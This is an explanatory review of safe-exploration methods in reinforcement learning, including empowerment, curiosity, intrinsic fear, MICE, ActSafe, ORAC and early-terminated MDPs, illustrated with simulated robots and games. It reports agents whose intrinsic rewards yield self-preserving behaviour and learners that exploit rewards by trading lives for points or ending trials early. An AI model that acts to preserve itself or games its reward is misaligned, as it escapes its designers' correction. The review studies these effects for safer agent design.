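An agent may cross a hazard to reach a better place within its horizon. In one of Salge and colleagues' block worlds, a stream of lava separates the small area where the agent starts from a larger one, and touching the lava is fatal. The agent usually picked up a block of earth a safe distance from the stream, placed it over the lava, and walked across. It never touched the lava, and it usually avoided removing blocks that kept the lava contained. The agent received no penalty for dying, but it avoided death because dying would end its ability to affect anything.

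The work by Salge and colleagues is the best case for control as a source of safety, but they gave the agent a complete model of its world, including how lava spreads and what it does to agents. The agent could therefore simulate fatal moves and reject them. A learner has to acquire that model, and lava is the most dangerous part of the world to learn about by experience.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, have since trained agents to seek empowerment without a ready-made model, in worlds much larger than a grid of lava and ice. Their method first learns a set of skills, or ways of acting that lead to distinguishable outcomes. It then estimates a state's empowerment by how well an observer could tell from the outcome which skill the agent had used there. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agents learned to gather materials, make tools, build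 shelters, and dodge or kill zombies and skeletons. The examples of survival come from one training run each, so they show that the behaviour can arise but not how reliably.

The training would have been hard on a real robot. The agents had 2 billion steps of experience in Crafter, and at first they chose every action at random. The method also copies a state and tries several skills from the copy, which is possible only in a simulator.

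Ji and colleagues also had to decide what the agent should have control over. In Crafter, they counted only the contents of its inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst. An agent would score highly for control over its health if it could set its health precisely, and the ability to lower it would count as much as the ability to raise it.

### Adding a reason to leave

To address the comfort zone problem, Mantiuk and colleagues propose combining the drives, as the summed reward did. They argue that the two complement each other because empowerment depends on a good model and information gain improves the model. In the simpler worlds, too, the combined rewards generally did at least as well as either drive alone. The balance between the drives was fixed in these experiments, but they suggest that future agents could change it to suit the environment.

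*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, already described empowerment as a complement to rewards based on learning, not a direct competitor. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) supports combining the two kinds of reward for exploration. Adding an empowerment bonus to an agent that already had a novelty bonus improved its performance on several simulated tasks, including moving a cube and finding a way through a maze. These comparisons measured learning speed and performance, so they can't show whether adding the bonus also makes an explorer safer.

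Ji and colleagues separate seeking empowerment from exploring. One policy moves the agent to a state with high empowerment, and after a fixed number of steps a randomly chosen skill takes over. For instance, a simulated four-legged "ant" walked to the centre of its arena and stayed there until a skill sent it off in some direction. This makes the agent leave its high-empowerment state at regular intervals, but the skills are not designed to avoid danger.

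A designer can also add empowerment to the reward for a task. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) tested the safety of such an agent by giving it a choice between a short, dangerous path and a longer, safer one. The agent preferred the longer path when empowerment had enough weight in the reward. But "dangerous" here meant that the agent's movements had less effect, which is the kind of danger empowerment measures. A robot near a stairwell, by contrast, can steer normally until it goes over the edge.

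### Staying alive because the start is boring

Agents can also learn to avoid death without any reward for control. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and rewarded them only for the error in their own predictions of what would happen next. They also removed the signal that a trial had ended, because that signal can reveal the game's goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets a point for every moment it stays alive will score highly without any other information.

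Without the signal, dying is an event like any other. In these games it returns the agent to the opening scene, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict as the game goes on. Losing the last life brings back the complete wall, so the agent learned to keep playing. Burda and colleagues observed it avoiding death in the games generally.

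The restart is what protects this agent. The wheeled robot cannot restart, and it has never been to the foot of the stairs, so a reward for surprise would draw it there. Even restarts do not protect an agent reliably. Mantiuk and colleagues' information-seeking agent had a related reward and began a new trial after each death, but it still died often because the ice attracted it more than the lava deterred it.

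### Staying alive to have more paths

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose an agent that maximises the variety of its future. At each step it receives

$$\alpha H(A\mid s)+\beta H(S'\mid s,a)$$

and it tries to maximise the total over time, discounted by $\gamma$ as usual. The first entropy is high when the agent chooses freely among many actions. The second is high when the result of an action is unpredictable, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each. A dead agent has one thing to do, which is to stay dead, so both entropies are 0 for the rest of time. Avoiding death follows from the arithmetic.

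This measure agreed with empowerment in the fatal cell, but it differs on ice. With $\alpha=1$ and a random choice among three actions, a step on open floor earns 1.58 bits, while a step on ice earns 1.58 bits plus $1.58\beta$ for the randomness of the outcome. Such an agent therefore values ice at least as much as floor, unless the ice is close to something deadly.

Whether the agent risks stepping onto the ice depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a step onto the ice carries a 5 per cent risk of sliding into lava. The step earns an extra 1.58 bits. With $\gamma=0.99$, an endless future on open floor is worth about 158 bits, so the risk lowers the expected return by nearly 8 bits and the agent stays off the ice. With $\gamma=0.9$, that future is worth about 16 bits, so the expected loss is about 0.7 bits and the agent takes the step.

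Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw the same trade-off in their simulations. When they made one of the four rooms random, agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time in it, and more far-sighted agents spent less. In another test, agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart while half of the track was unreliable. Agents with a larger $\beta$ spent more time on the unreliable half, which could shorten their lives considerably.

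Some of the behaviour looks like self-preservation. A simulated mouse led a cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. The mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risked capture when it was close to starving. But the agents did not stay as far from death as they could. When balancing a pole, an agent that received a point for every moment alive kept it almost upright, the safest position, while the variety-seeking agent swung it from side to side. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the behaviour somewhat risky once an agent's basic needs are met.

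Kiefer objects that these agents owe their apparently purposeful behaviour to a "survival instinct" implicit in how the modeller divides the system into states and actions. In Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' last experiment, for example, the designers chose to end a four-legged robot's trial for good if its body touched the ground or rose too high. Many real robots can get up after a fall, and a stairwell doesn't end a trial unless the designers specify that it does.

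Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues computed the best policy from known rules for most of their examples, as Salge and colleagues did for the lava bridge. The mouse therefore didn't have to learn from experience what the cat would do to it. The four-legged robot learned by trial and error, but in a simulator, where a fall only ended the trial.

### Does this protect anyone else?

If the wheeled robot runs over someone's foot, it keeps as much control and as many open paths as before. A curiosity reward may even favour doing it, at least the first time, because the person's reaction is hard to predict. The rewards described so far protect the agent or its supply of new experiences, and other people benefit only when their interests happen to match the agent's.

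An agent that seeks empowerment for itself sometimes helps others too. Salge and colleagues point out that a second agent with a similar body could use a staircase that the first had built for itself. They also calculated that a flying or non-climbing agent, if put in a climbing agent's place while it was rebuilding its world, would usually have had less empowerment than the climber. The climber's changes made the world better for climbers, and any benefit or harm to other agents was incidental.

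Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested whether a variety-seeking agent would give another creature more freedom. Their agent shares an arena with a pet that wanders at random, and it can use a lever to open or close a fence that blocks only the pet. With $\beta=0$, the agent left the fence open about half the time, and the pet stayed mostly on one side. With $\beta=1$, it left the fence open almost all the time, even though working the lever would have given it more variety. The researchers describe this as a basic form of altruism.

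The agent opens the fence for the pet because the pet's position is part of the agent's description of the state. A pet that roams more makes that state more varied, whether it is contented or panicking. If the designers had left the pet's position out of the description, the agent would have had no reason to open the fence for it. An empowerment-seeking agent would benefit from being able to control where the pet goes, but not from the pet's random steps. As long as those steps don't depend on what the agent does, they add the same amount to both entropies and cancel out.

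## Can avoidance of danger be built into the learner's own rewards?

Rewards for control or variety protect a learner only when danger happens to reduce its control or variety. A designer can instead give the learner an internal signal about danger. Under Berlyne's strict test, this signal is not intrinsic, because someone must first specify which events count as harm. But the learner then estimates on its own how close it is to such an event and can react before the harm occurs.

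### Why learners repeat their disasters

One early design, first published in 2016, is for a learner that has an accident and later forgets it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied the deep Q-network, or DQN, which estimates values with a neural network instead of a table. A table's entry for the edge of the stairwell doesn't change while the robot is elsewhere, but a network uses the same adjustable numbers for every state, so training on one part of the room can change the estimates for another.

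A DQN trains on a store of past steps, often only the recent ones. Once the robot has learned to avoid the stairwell, its falls drop out of the store or become a tiny fraction of it. Its value estimates near the edge can then drift upwards until it goes back and falls again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember not to. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help, because the penalty leaves the store with the fall.

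They built a small game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right each turn, plus some random noise. The reward is the player's position, so it is higher further to the right, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the trial ends. The solution is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above. The DQN soon found a good policy, but with further training it switched to always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 turns.

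*Intrinsic fear* adds a second network, the fear model $F$, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within $k_r$ steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few states of the trial, as many as this "fear radius" $k_r$, in a danger store and the earlier ones in a safe store. It trains $F$ on equal numbers from each. Since catastrophes are rare, the algorithm can afford to keep every danger state, and $F$ goes on seeing them long after the DQN's own store has lost them. The DQN then adjusts its estimate for the last action towards

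$$y_t=r_t+\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-\lambda F(s_{t+1})$$

The first two terms make up the usual target, which is the reward plus the value of the best next action (Lipton and colleagues leave out the discount factor here). The last term subtracts the fear, scaled by a "fear factor" $\lambda$ that the algorithm phases in gradually. On Adventure Seeker, $\lambda$ was 40 and the fear radius was 5. If $F$ is 0.5 near the edge, a step there has a penalty of 20 and a reward of less than 1.

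Every learner with intrinsic fear stopped dying on Adventure Seeker within 14 runs, while the plain DQN kept dying periodically. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often, but this did not help. Intrinsic fear has to cover the approach to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe.

The fear radius has to be long enough for the learner to react. With a short radius in Cart-Pole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, some learners survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the failing learners, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. In the successful ones, it often gave intermediate values of 0.1 to 0.5, which distinguished mildly dangerous states from hopeless ones. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20.

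They also tested three Atari games and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand trials, while the one with fear learned quickly. In Asteroids, fear raised the score and reduced the deaths. In Seaquest, it raised the score, but the learner died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the learner may have found a way to trade lives for points. The fear factor in these games was only 0.5, so points could outweigh fear fairly easily.

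A large fear factor can distort the task. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, fear lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the loss is at most 0.005. With $\lambda=40$ it could reach 0.4, or 40 per cent of the highest possible average. The assumption that good policies stay well away from danger is also strong. The wheeled robot's short route runs beside the stairwell for ten squares, and a fear model would probably learn to avoid all of them, even on a day when the route was worth the risk.

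For this method, the designer needs only a way to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened and a rough idea of how far ahead the learner must see it coming. But the danger store starts empty, so the learner has to suffer at least one catastrophe, and probably one of each kind. Cart-Pole has four kinds, since the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of the screen. Records of the pole falling left don't teach the learner that the ends of the screen are dangerous. The theory doesn't give a useful estimate of how many accidents the learner needs. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the fear model's errors contains a factor of 3,200, so even for a classifier with a single adjustable threshold, it guarantees nothing until the classifier has trained on about 13,000 states.

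### Why estimates of cost come out too low

With intrinsic fear, the designer must again guess a penalty. A constrained learner doesn't need that guess, but it still has to estimate the cost that will follow from each action. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that these estimates are usually too low, and that this is a key reason constrained learners exceed their limits during training.

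The bias comes from picking the smallest of several noisy numbers. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The smaller estimate is 12 only if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 8. The average is therefore 9, although neither estimate is biased by itself. With four such actions, the average falls to 8.25. In general,

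$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a'}\big(Q_C(s',a')+\text{noise}\big)\big]\le\min_{a'}Q_C(s',a')$$

where $Q_C$ is the true future cost. A learner that is over its limit looks for the cheapest actions, so it tends to pick those whose cost it has underestimated. It then uses the low figure to estimate the cost of the step before. If the estimate is 1 too low at each of ten steps in a row, the first one ends up about 9.5 too low with a discount factor of 0.99.

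Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two standard constrained algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with the average cost over 1,000 actual trials under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training. A route with high reward and high cost can therefore appear to be within the cost limit, so the learner takes it.

A simple remedy for the bias is to train two cost networks and use the higher estimate. Gao and colleagues found that this reduced the bias but did not remove it, because the two networks' errors remained correlated. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of several estimates, though it describes this as a heuristic.

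### A memory of costly states

Gao and colleagues' own remedy, MICE, raises the estimates only in places that resemble past trouble. It keeps a memory of states in which the learner has recently incurred a cost. For the current state $s_t$, it finds the ten most similar states in memory, $s_1$ to $s_{10}$, and computes an *intrinsic cost*

$$c^I_t=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}}$$

where $l_i$ is the distance between compressed descriptions of $s_t$ and $s_i$, and $\xi$ is 0.001. If all ten remembered states match the current one exactly, the intrinsic cost is about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. (The algorithm rescales these numbers before it uses them.) The learner then updates its cost estimate towards

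$$c^E+\beta c^I+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s',a')\big]$$

where $c^E$ is the cost that the environment reports.

Too much intrinsic cost would make the learner too cautious, so the algorithm adjusts the weight $\beta$ during training. It compares its cost estimates with the actual costs of recent trials, raising $\beta$ when the estimates are too low and lowering it when they are too high. It also multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$-th update, so the intrinsic cost fades over training and the estimates can converge to the true values.

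Gao and colleagues say that the memory also prevents the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. This is less certain over a long training run, because the memory holds costly states only from the previous round of training, whereas the danger store keeps all of them. If the learner avoided costly states for long enough, the memory might hold few of them.

They tested MICE on four navigation tasks, in which simulated robots had to avoid hazards or stay inside boundaries, and on four running tasks with a speed limit. They trained each learner for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25 per trial, and repeated each run with six random seeds. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less than the other constrained algorithms did, and never exceeded it on the running tasks. It earned similar or higher rewards, and its cost estimates were much closer to the true values.

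In another test, they replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and the learner broke its limit more often with 5 than with 3. So the benefit comes from raising the estimates in the right places rather than everywhere.

However, a robot that never exceeds its limit can still do a lot of harm. With a limit of 25 units of cost per trial, it can drive through hazards in every trial. Trials lasted at most 1,000 steps, so each run contained at least 10,000 trials, and a robot exactly at its limit would have collected at least 250,000 units of cost. Gao and colleagues found that the learner also complied with a limit of 0 on one navigation task.

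They also prove an upper bound on the average cost after each update:

$$J_C\le d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the limit, $I$ is the total intrinsic cost, and $\varphi$ caps how much the policy can change in one update. The number $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in future cost, in any one state, from choosing actions by the new policy instead of the old. The $-I$ term makes the bound tighter than CPO's. But with the experiments' settings ($\varphi=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$), the last term is $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, that term is 140, while the limit is only 25. The measured results are therefore better evidence for the method than the bound is.

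MICE needs an accurate cost signal from the environment at every step, and it has to incur costs before it can store any in memory. The intrinsic cost is close to zero in states far from any it remembers, so it would not have kept the wheeled robot from its first fall. The convergence proof for its estimates assumes that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the deadly ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that collecting unsafe examples would be too expensive in fields such as autonomous driving. For those fields, they suggest filling the memory from existing data, which means the learner would rely on accidents others have already had.

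### Curiosity inside a limit

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) explains that a learner needs to encounter unsafe states to model the world accurately, but needs complete knowledge of the hazards to avoid them all. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this conflict by assuming that the learner already knows what is harmful and only has to learn how its actions move it through the world.

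The learner keeps a statistical model of those movements. For each state and action, the model gives a predicted next state and a margin of error $\sigma$, which shrinks as the learner gathers data nearby. All the worlds that stay within the margins form a set $\mathcal{M}$ of plausible models. Before each trial, the learner picks a policy $\pi$ by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{f'\in\mathcal{M}}J_c(\pi,f')\le d$$

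The left-hand side represents curiosity, which leads the learner to seek states where its model is uncertain. The right-hand side restricts the learner to policies whose expected cost $J_c$ stays within the limit $d$ even in the worst plausible world. After a fixed number of trials, the learner stops exploring for its own sake and pursues the task reward under the same constraint.

Suppose the wheeled robot knows where the stairwell is but has never driven on the tiles around it. It drifts sideways by up to 10 centimetres on carpet, but as far as it knows, it might drift by 60 on tiles. A route over tiles that passes 40 centimetres from the edge therefore fails the test, because the robot could plausibly go over. The same tiles cover a corner far from the stairs, and the robot's uncertainty about them makes that corner attractive. It practises there safely and finds that it never drifts more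 than 20 centimetres, so the route past the stairwell becomes acceptable.

This works only if the tiles by the stairs behave like those in the corner. As and colleagues state such assumptions explicitly. The movements and costs must change smoothly, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results. The true world must lie within the margins of error throughout training, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner must know the cost function and start with at least one safe policy, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner tries keeps its expected cost within the limit, from the first trial onwards. This guarantee is much stronger than anything Lipton and colleagues or Gao and colleagues prove, but it limits cost only on average, so the first trial may still end in a fall unless $d$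 is 0.

The proof also shows that the learner ends up close to the best policy it can reach through a series of safe expansions. If a better policy exists that no such series leads to, the learner won't find it. The number of trials the proof requires grows at least with the sixth power of trial length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of trials by at least 64.

In the tests closest to the theory, ActSafe learned to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a cart. It explored for ten trials with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides its own margins of error, and incurred no safety penalties. A version without the pessimism did incur penalties, and so did OPAX, a curiosity-driven learner with no constraint. ActSafe finished with somewhat lower rewards than either.

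For robots that see through a camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used the disagreement between them as the margin of error. Instead of searching for the worst plausible world, they used a simpler rule that adds a multiple of the disagreement to the cost. Disagreement therefore increases both the learner's curiosity reward and the cost. Because the multiple is a setting to tune, the guarantee doesn't formally cover this version.

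This version does not start safely either. Because As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network, they gave every learner a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. The warm-up is less than 5 per cent of the training data, but at 1,000 steps per trial it lasts 200 trials. They justify it as practice under supervision. After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded its limit far less than three other algorithms on navigation tasks, though it earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In three harder tasks, where the robot got little or no reward until it was close to its goal, ActSafe did much better than a learner that pursued only the task reward, and it exceeded its limit once.

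A simulator can take the place of the warm-up. In another experiment, the learner practised for 300,000 steps in one simulated world and then moved to another with different motors or floor friction. When As and colleagues removed the pessimism, the learner did not always stay safe after the move.

The constraint sometimes made learning faster. On a version of the pole-balancing task with rare rewards, ActSafe had explored enough after a million steps, while OPAX needed about 250,000 more. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe had a smaller region to explore and so found the rewards sooner.

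Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) extends a similar guarantee to learners that don't know the cost function in advance. It adds uncertainty about costs to the pessimistic estimate, but the learner still needs a reliable margin of error for costs it has never incurred. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) cuts down exploration by reducing uncertainty only where the task requires it, so the robot would not need to study the tiles if its best route ran over carpet.

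### When a cautious learner is wrong

Pessimism can fail too, as McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) show with a small maze in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A short path to the goal passes a spot where a guard may be waiting. Its cost is 2 without the guard and 20 with him. A longer path always has a cost of 4, and the limit is 5. If the guard is there 15 per cent of the time, the short path's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit. But McCarthy and colleagues also require the average over the worst 5 per cent of trials to stay within the limit. On the short path that average is 20, so the learner should take the long one.

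An ordinary constrained learner took the short path in all ten runs. WCSAC, an existing algorithm that estimates the cost of the worst trials, found the long path in six of ten runs. When the guard was there only 10 per cent of the time, WCSAC found the long path in three. In the other runs it took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and so never went far enough along it to learn the true cost.

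Their algorithm, ORAC, explores on an *optimistic* estimate of cost. It trains several cost networks and, for each action, uses

$$\hat{Q}_C=\mu_C-\beta_C\,\sigma_C$$

where $\mu_C$ is the average of their estimates, $\sigma_C$ the spread between them, and $\beta_C$ the degree of optimism. A pessimistic learner would add the spread instead. ORAC is optimistic about reward as well, and shifts its actions towards those that look good on both counts. It does this only while gathering experience, and it trains the final policy on the ordinary cautious estimates. ORAC found the long path in all ten runs with the guard present 15 per cent of the time, and in eight runs with the guard present 10 per cent of the time.

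The table shows what could be gained or lost on an unfamiliar route with an average estimate of 6, a spread of 2 and a limit of 5.

| Estimate of cost | Value | Decision | If the true cost is 4 | If the true cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 6 + 2 = 8 | Stay away | Misses a permitted route | Avoids the harm |
| Optimistic | 6 − 2 = 4 | Try it | Finds a permitted route | Learns the cost by paying it |

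A learner that is too optimistic discovers its mistake by exploring, but one that is too pessimistic can stay wrong for ever if it never collects evidence against its belief. ActSafe partly solves this by using curiosity to send the learner to gather evidence from safe places nearby, which works only where such places exist.

McCarthy and colleagues and Gao and colleagues seem to disagree about whether learners underestimate or overestimate costs. Both can be right, since the errors depend on the algorithm and on where it has been. A learner that often exceeds its cost limit keeps choosing actions whose costs it underestimates. If a learner stays away from a path, it keeps its old estimate of that path's cost, even if the estimate is too high.

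Outside the maze, optimism made less difference. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, ORAC and WCSAC had nearly the same reward (34.2 and 33.8) and the same average cost (about 5). On a harder navigation task, the average cost over the worse half of trials was 9.6 for ORAC, which was under the limit, and 11.9 for WCSAC. Over the worst quarter of trials, both exceeded the limit, ORAC by more. In a simulation of a building that has to stay comfortable through power cuts, ORAC earned a higher reward than WCSAC at a slightly higher cost, and both stayed within the limit.

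These figures come from tests of the learned policy, not from the exploration that produced it. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and is meant only to produce a safe policy at deployment. ORAC also needs the environment to report costs, and it does not limit the harm the learner does before its estimates are right. That may be acceptable in the building, where a mistake leaves a room a few degrees too cold and the learner can try again the next day, but an optimistic robot at the stairwell would learn how dangerous the stairs are only by falling.

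## When should a trial be stopped because it has become unsafe?

A learner whose cost estimates are still wrong will sometimes take a harmful action, and the designer can limit the damage by ending the trial at that point. People who train simulated walking robots have long saved time by ending a trial when the robot falls over. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) turned this practice into a general method for problems with a limit on accumulated cost.

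### Ending the trial at the limit

An Early Terminated MDP, or ET-MDP, is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that replaces a constrained one. During each trial, the program adds up the costs so far, $C_t=c_1+\dots+c_t$. As long as this total is within the limit $d$, the trial continues as usual. When the total passes $d$, the trial moves to an end state that the learner can't leave, and the learner receives a fixed *terminal reward* $r_e$. The new reward is

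$$r'(s,C,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } C\le d\\ r_e & \text{if } C>d\end{cases}$$

A trial that is going badly but incurs no costs runs to its normal end. The designer doesn't need a separate estimate of future cost or an adjustable multiplier $\lambda$, and almost any standard algorithm can learn the new problem.

Sun and colleagues prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, the best policy for the ET-MDP is also the best policy for the constrained problem. A policy that stays within the limit never triggers the stop, so it receives the same reward in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit receives only the reward it collected before the stop, plus $r_e$, so a low enough $r_e$ makes every such policy score worse than the best permitted one.

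Without a suitable terminal reward, a robot can score higher by ending the trial early. Suppose the door in the wheeled robot's room is worth only 20 points. The wall route takes 30 moves and scores −10, while a fall after nine moves scores −9. If the terminal reward $r_e$ is 0, the robot does better by driving into the stairwell, because it stops losing a point for each move. Any $r_e$ below −1 removes this incentive. Designers can also keep ordinary rewards positive, so that stopping early always forfeits reward. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a four-legged robot to cross obstacles, adds 0.5 points for every step the robot survives and replaces negative totals with zero.

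The proof also assumes that at least one policy stays within the limit and that the world is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A policy that starts from a given state therefore either always breaks the limit or never does. If wheels can slip, the same policy may break it in some trials and not in others.

### When outcomes are random

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of what goes wrong when the environment is random. The learner chooses between two actions and has a cost limit of 0.5. It collects the reward only if the action's cost has not ended the trial.

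| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Always 0.5 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Average cost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward if the trial continues | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average reward if the limit applies to expected cost | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average reward if each trial stops above the limit | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A limit on expected cost permits both actions, so the learner should take action 2. If the limit instead applies to each trial, half the trials with action 2 end before they earn any reward, so action 1 is better.

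An ET-MDP applies the limit to each trial. Action 2 is therefore worth $0.4+r_e/2$, which is less than 0.5 when $r_e$ is below 0.2. With the low terminal reward that the proof requires, the learner chooses action 1, although action 2 is the best policy for the constrained problem. The claimed equivalence fails here, and lowering $r_e$ further cannot restore it.

The same thing happens to the wheeled robot when wheel slip makes the short route risky. The door is again worth 100 points and the trial stops at the first fall, so $r_e$ acts as a fixed penalty for falling, which the designer has to guess. If the penalty is below roughly 150, the robot always takes the short route, and above that it never does. The best policy under a limit of one fall per hundred trials mixes the two routes, but no fixed penalty makes the robot do this.

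A limit on each trial is often more sensible. Chen and colleagues give the examples of a game that ends when the player's health runs out and a robot that has to stop when its energy is gone. Energy left over in other trials doesn't help the robot. They also point out that the best action then depends on the remaining budget. A robot with a nearly full battery can safely take a detour that would strand it if taken later in the trial. Sun and colleagues' program tracks the accumulated cost, but their theory covers only policies that don't depend on it.

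A sharp cut-off also makes learning harder. Chen and colleagues describe a learner with a remaining budget of $b$ and three actions. The actions cost slightly less than $b$, exactly $b$ and slightly more than $b$, and give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. A tiny increase in the budget doubles the reward the learner can get. The learner would have to know the costs almost perfectly to choose well, so they prove their results only for costs that come in fixed units. They suggest that a designer with continuous costs could tolerate slight overspending.

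### What early stopping saves

Sun and colleagues argue that early stopping makes learning faster because the learner doesn't have to study states it should never enter. They measure this by *regret*, the reward the learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. They consider a deterministic world with $|S|$ states, of which $|S_c|$ are forbidden, and assume that a learner that enters a forbidden state stays among forbidden states. In the worst case, regret is proportional to the number of states. The ET-MDP replaces all the forbidden states with a single end state, so for some algorithm that solves it, the ratio of worst-case regrets is

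$$\frac{\text{regret in the constrained problem}}{\text{regret in the ET-MDP}}\ge\frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_c|+1}$$

If 40 of 100 states are forbidden, the ratio is at least 100/61, or about 1.64. If 90 are forbidden, it is at least 9.1. Stopped trials also take fewer steps, a further benefit that the calculation leaves out.

These numbers are less informative than they look because the ratio compares worst cases from two different worlds. The constrained learner's worst case comes from a world whose limit is so loose that every policy meets it, and early stopping would save nothing there. The ratio also measures lost reward, not the number of times the learner entered a forbidden state.

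### Learning from a small part of the world

Early stopping can also slow learning, because the learner seldom sees anything beyond the places where its trials end. Sun and colleagues call this *limited state visitation*. They let an agent move at random from the centre of a small world containing strips of lava. The agent wandered widely when the lava had no effect, but saw much less of the world when touching the lava ended the trial. Such a learner needs a policy that also works in places it has hardly visited.

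*HASARD* (2025), a set of test worlds that the agent sees through a camera, has a setting that ends the trial at the first safety violation. In this setting, PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm, learned a safe policy for only one world, where the agent must climb down a cave without falling. Agents trained without the constraint jumped there, earned a small reward for the first leap, and ended the trial by hitting the ground.

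To deal with limited visitation, Sun and colleagues borrow an idea from meta-learning, where a learner practises many tasks to adapt quickly to new ones. They treat each starting position as a separate task. A small recurrent network, the *context model*, condenses the last few states, actions and rewards into a handful of numbers, which the policy and the value estimate both receive as extra input. A history of three steps worked well in all their mazes.

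When every trial began in the centre of the maze, TD3 did much better with a context model than without one. The agent's current position in a maze is all the information it needs to choose the next move, so the context model doesn't supply missing information. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model helps the learner generalise from the places it has seen.

### How well it works

The main maze test used a square maze with sides of length 16 and trials of 32 steps. The agent earned 30 points for every step it spent at the target and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Touching lava ended the trial with a reward of −10, which made lava worse than waiting, since an agent that never found the target would lose only 3.2 points in a full trial. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

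| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| ET-MDP with context model | 10 | 8 |
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 |

Sun and colleagues also tested tasks that allowed a limited amount of unsafe behavior. A simulated point and a simulated car had to reach goals without entering hazards too often, with limits of 25 and 50 units of cost per trial. In a third task, a point collected apples among bombs, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per trial, which makes sense only as an average over many trials.

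In these tests they ended the trial at the first cost, as if every limit were zero. Their method finished with the best combination of high reward and low cost on all three tasks. On the car task, the zero limit led to higher rewards and lower costs than a version that gave the learner information about its remaining budget and time.

They give a counterexample in which this stricter rule would fail. An agent starts inside a ring of costly ground with its goal outside, and its cost budget allows one crossing. If the trial ends at the first cost, the agent never learns how to behave outside the ring. For such tasks, the program has to track the real budget.

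In the budget tasks, lowering the terminal reward $r_e$ reduced both costs and rewards, although in theory, once $r_e is low enough, lowering it further leaves the best policy unchanged. The randomness of these tasks could explain the difference, since in random environments the terminal reward acts as an ordinary penalty, but so could imperfect learning.

When simulated robots had to run without falling, TD3 learned to run only if a fall ended the trial, whether or not it used the context model. The fastest policy in these tasks doesn't involve falling, so ending the trial after a fall removes useless experience without ruling out anything the robot needs.

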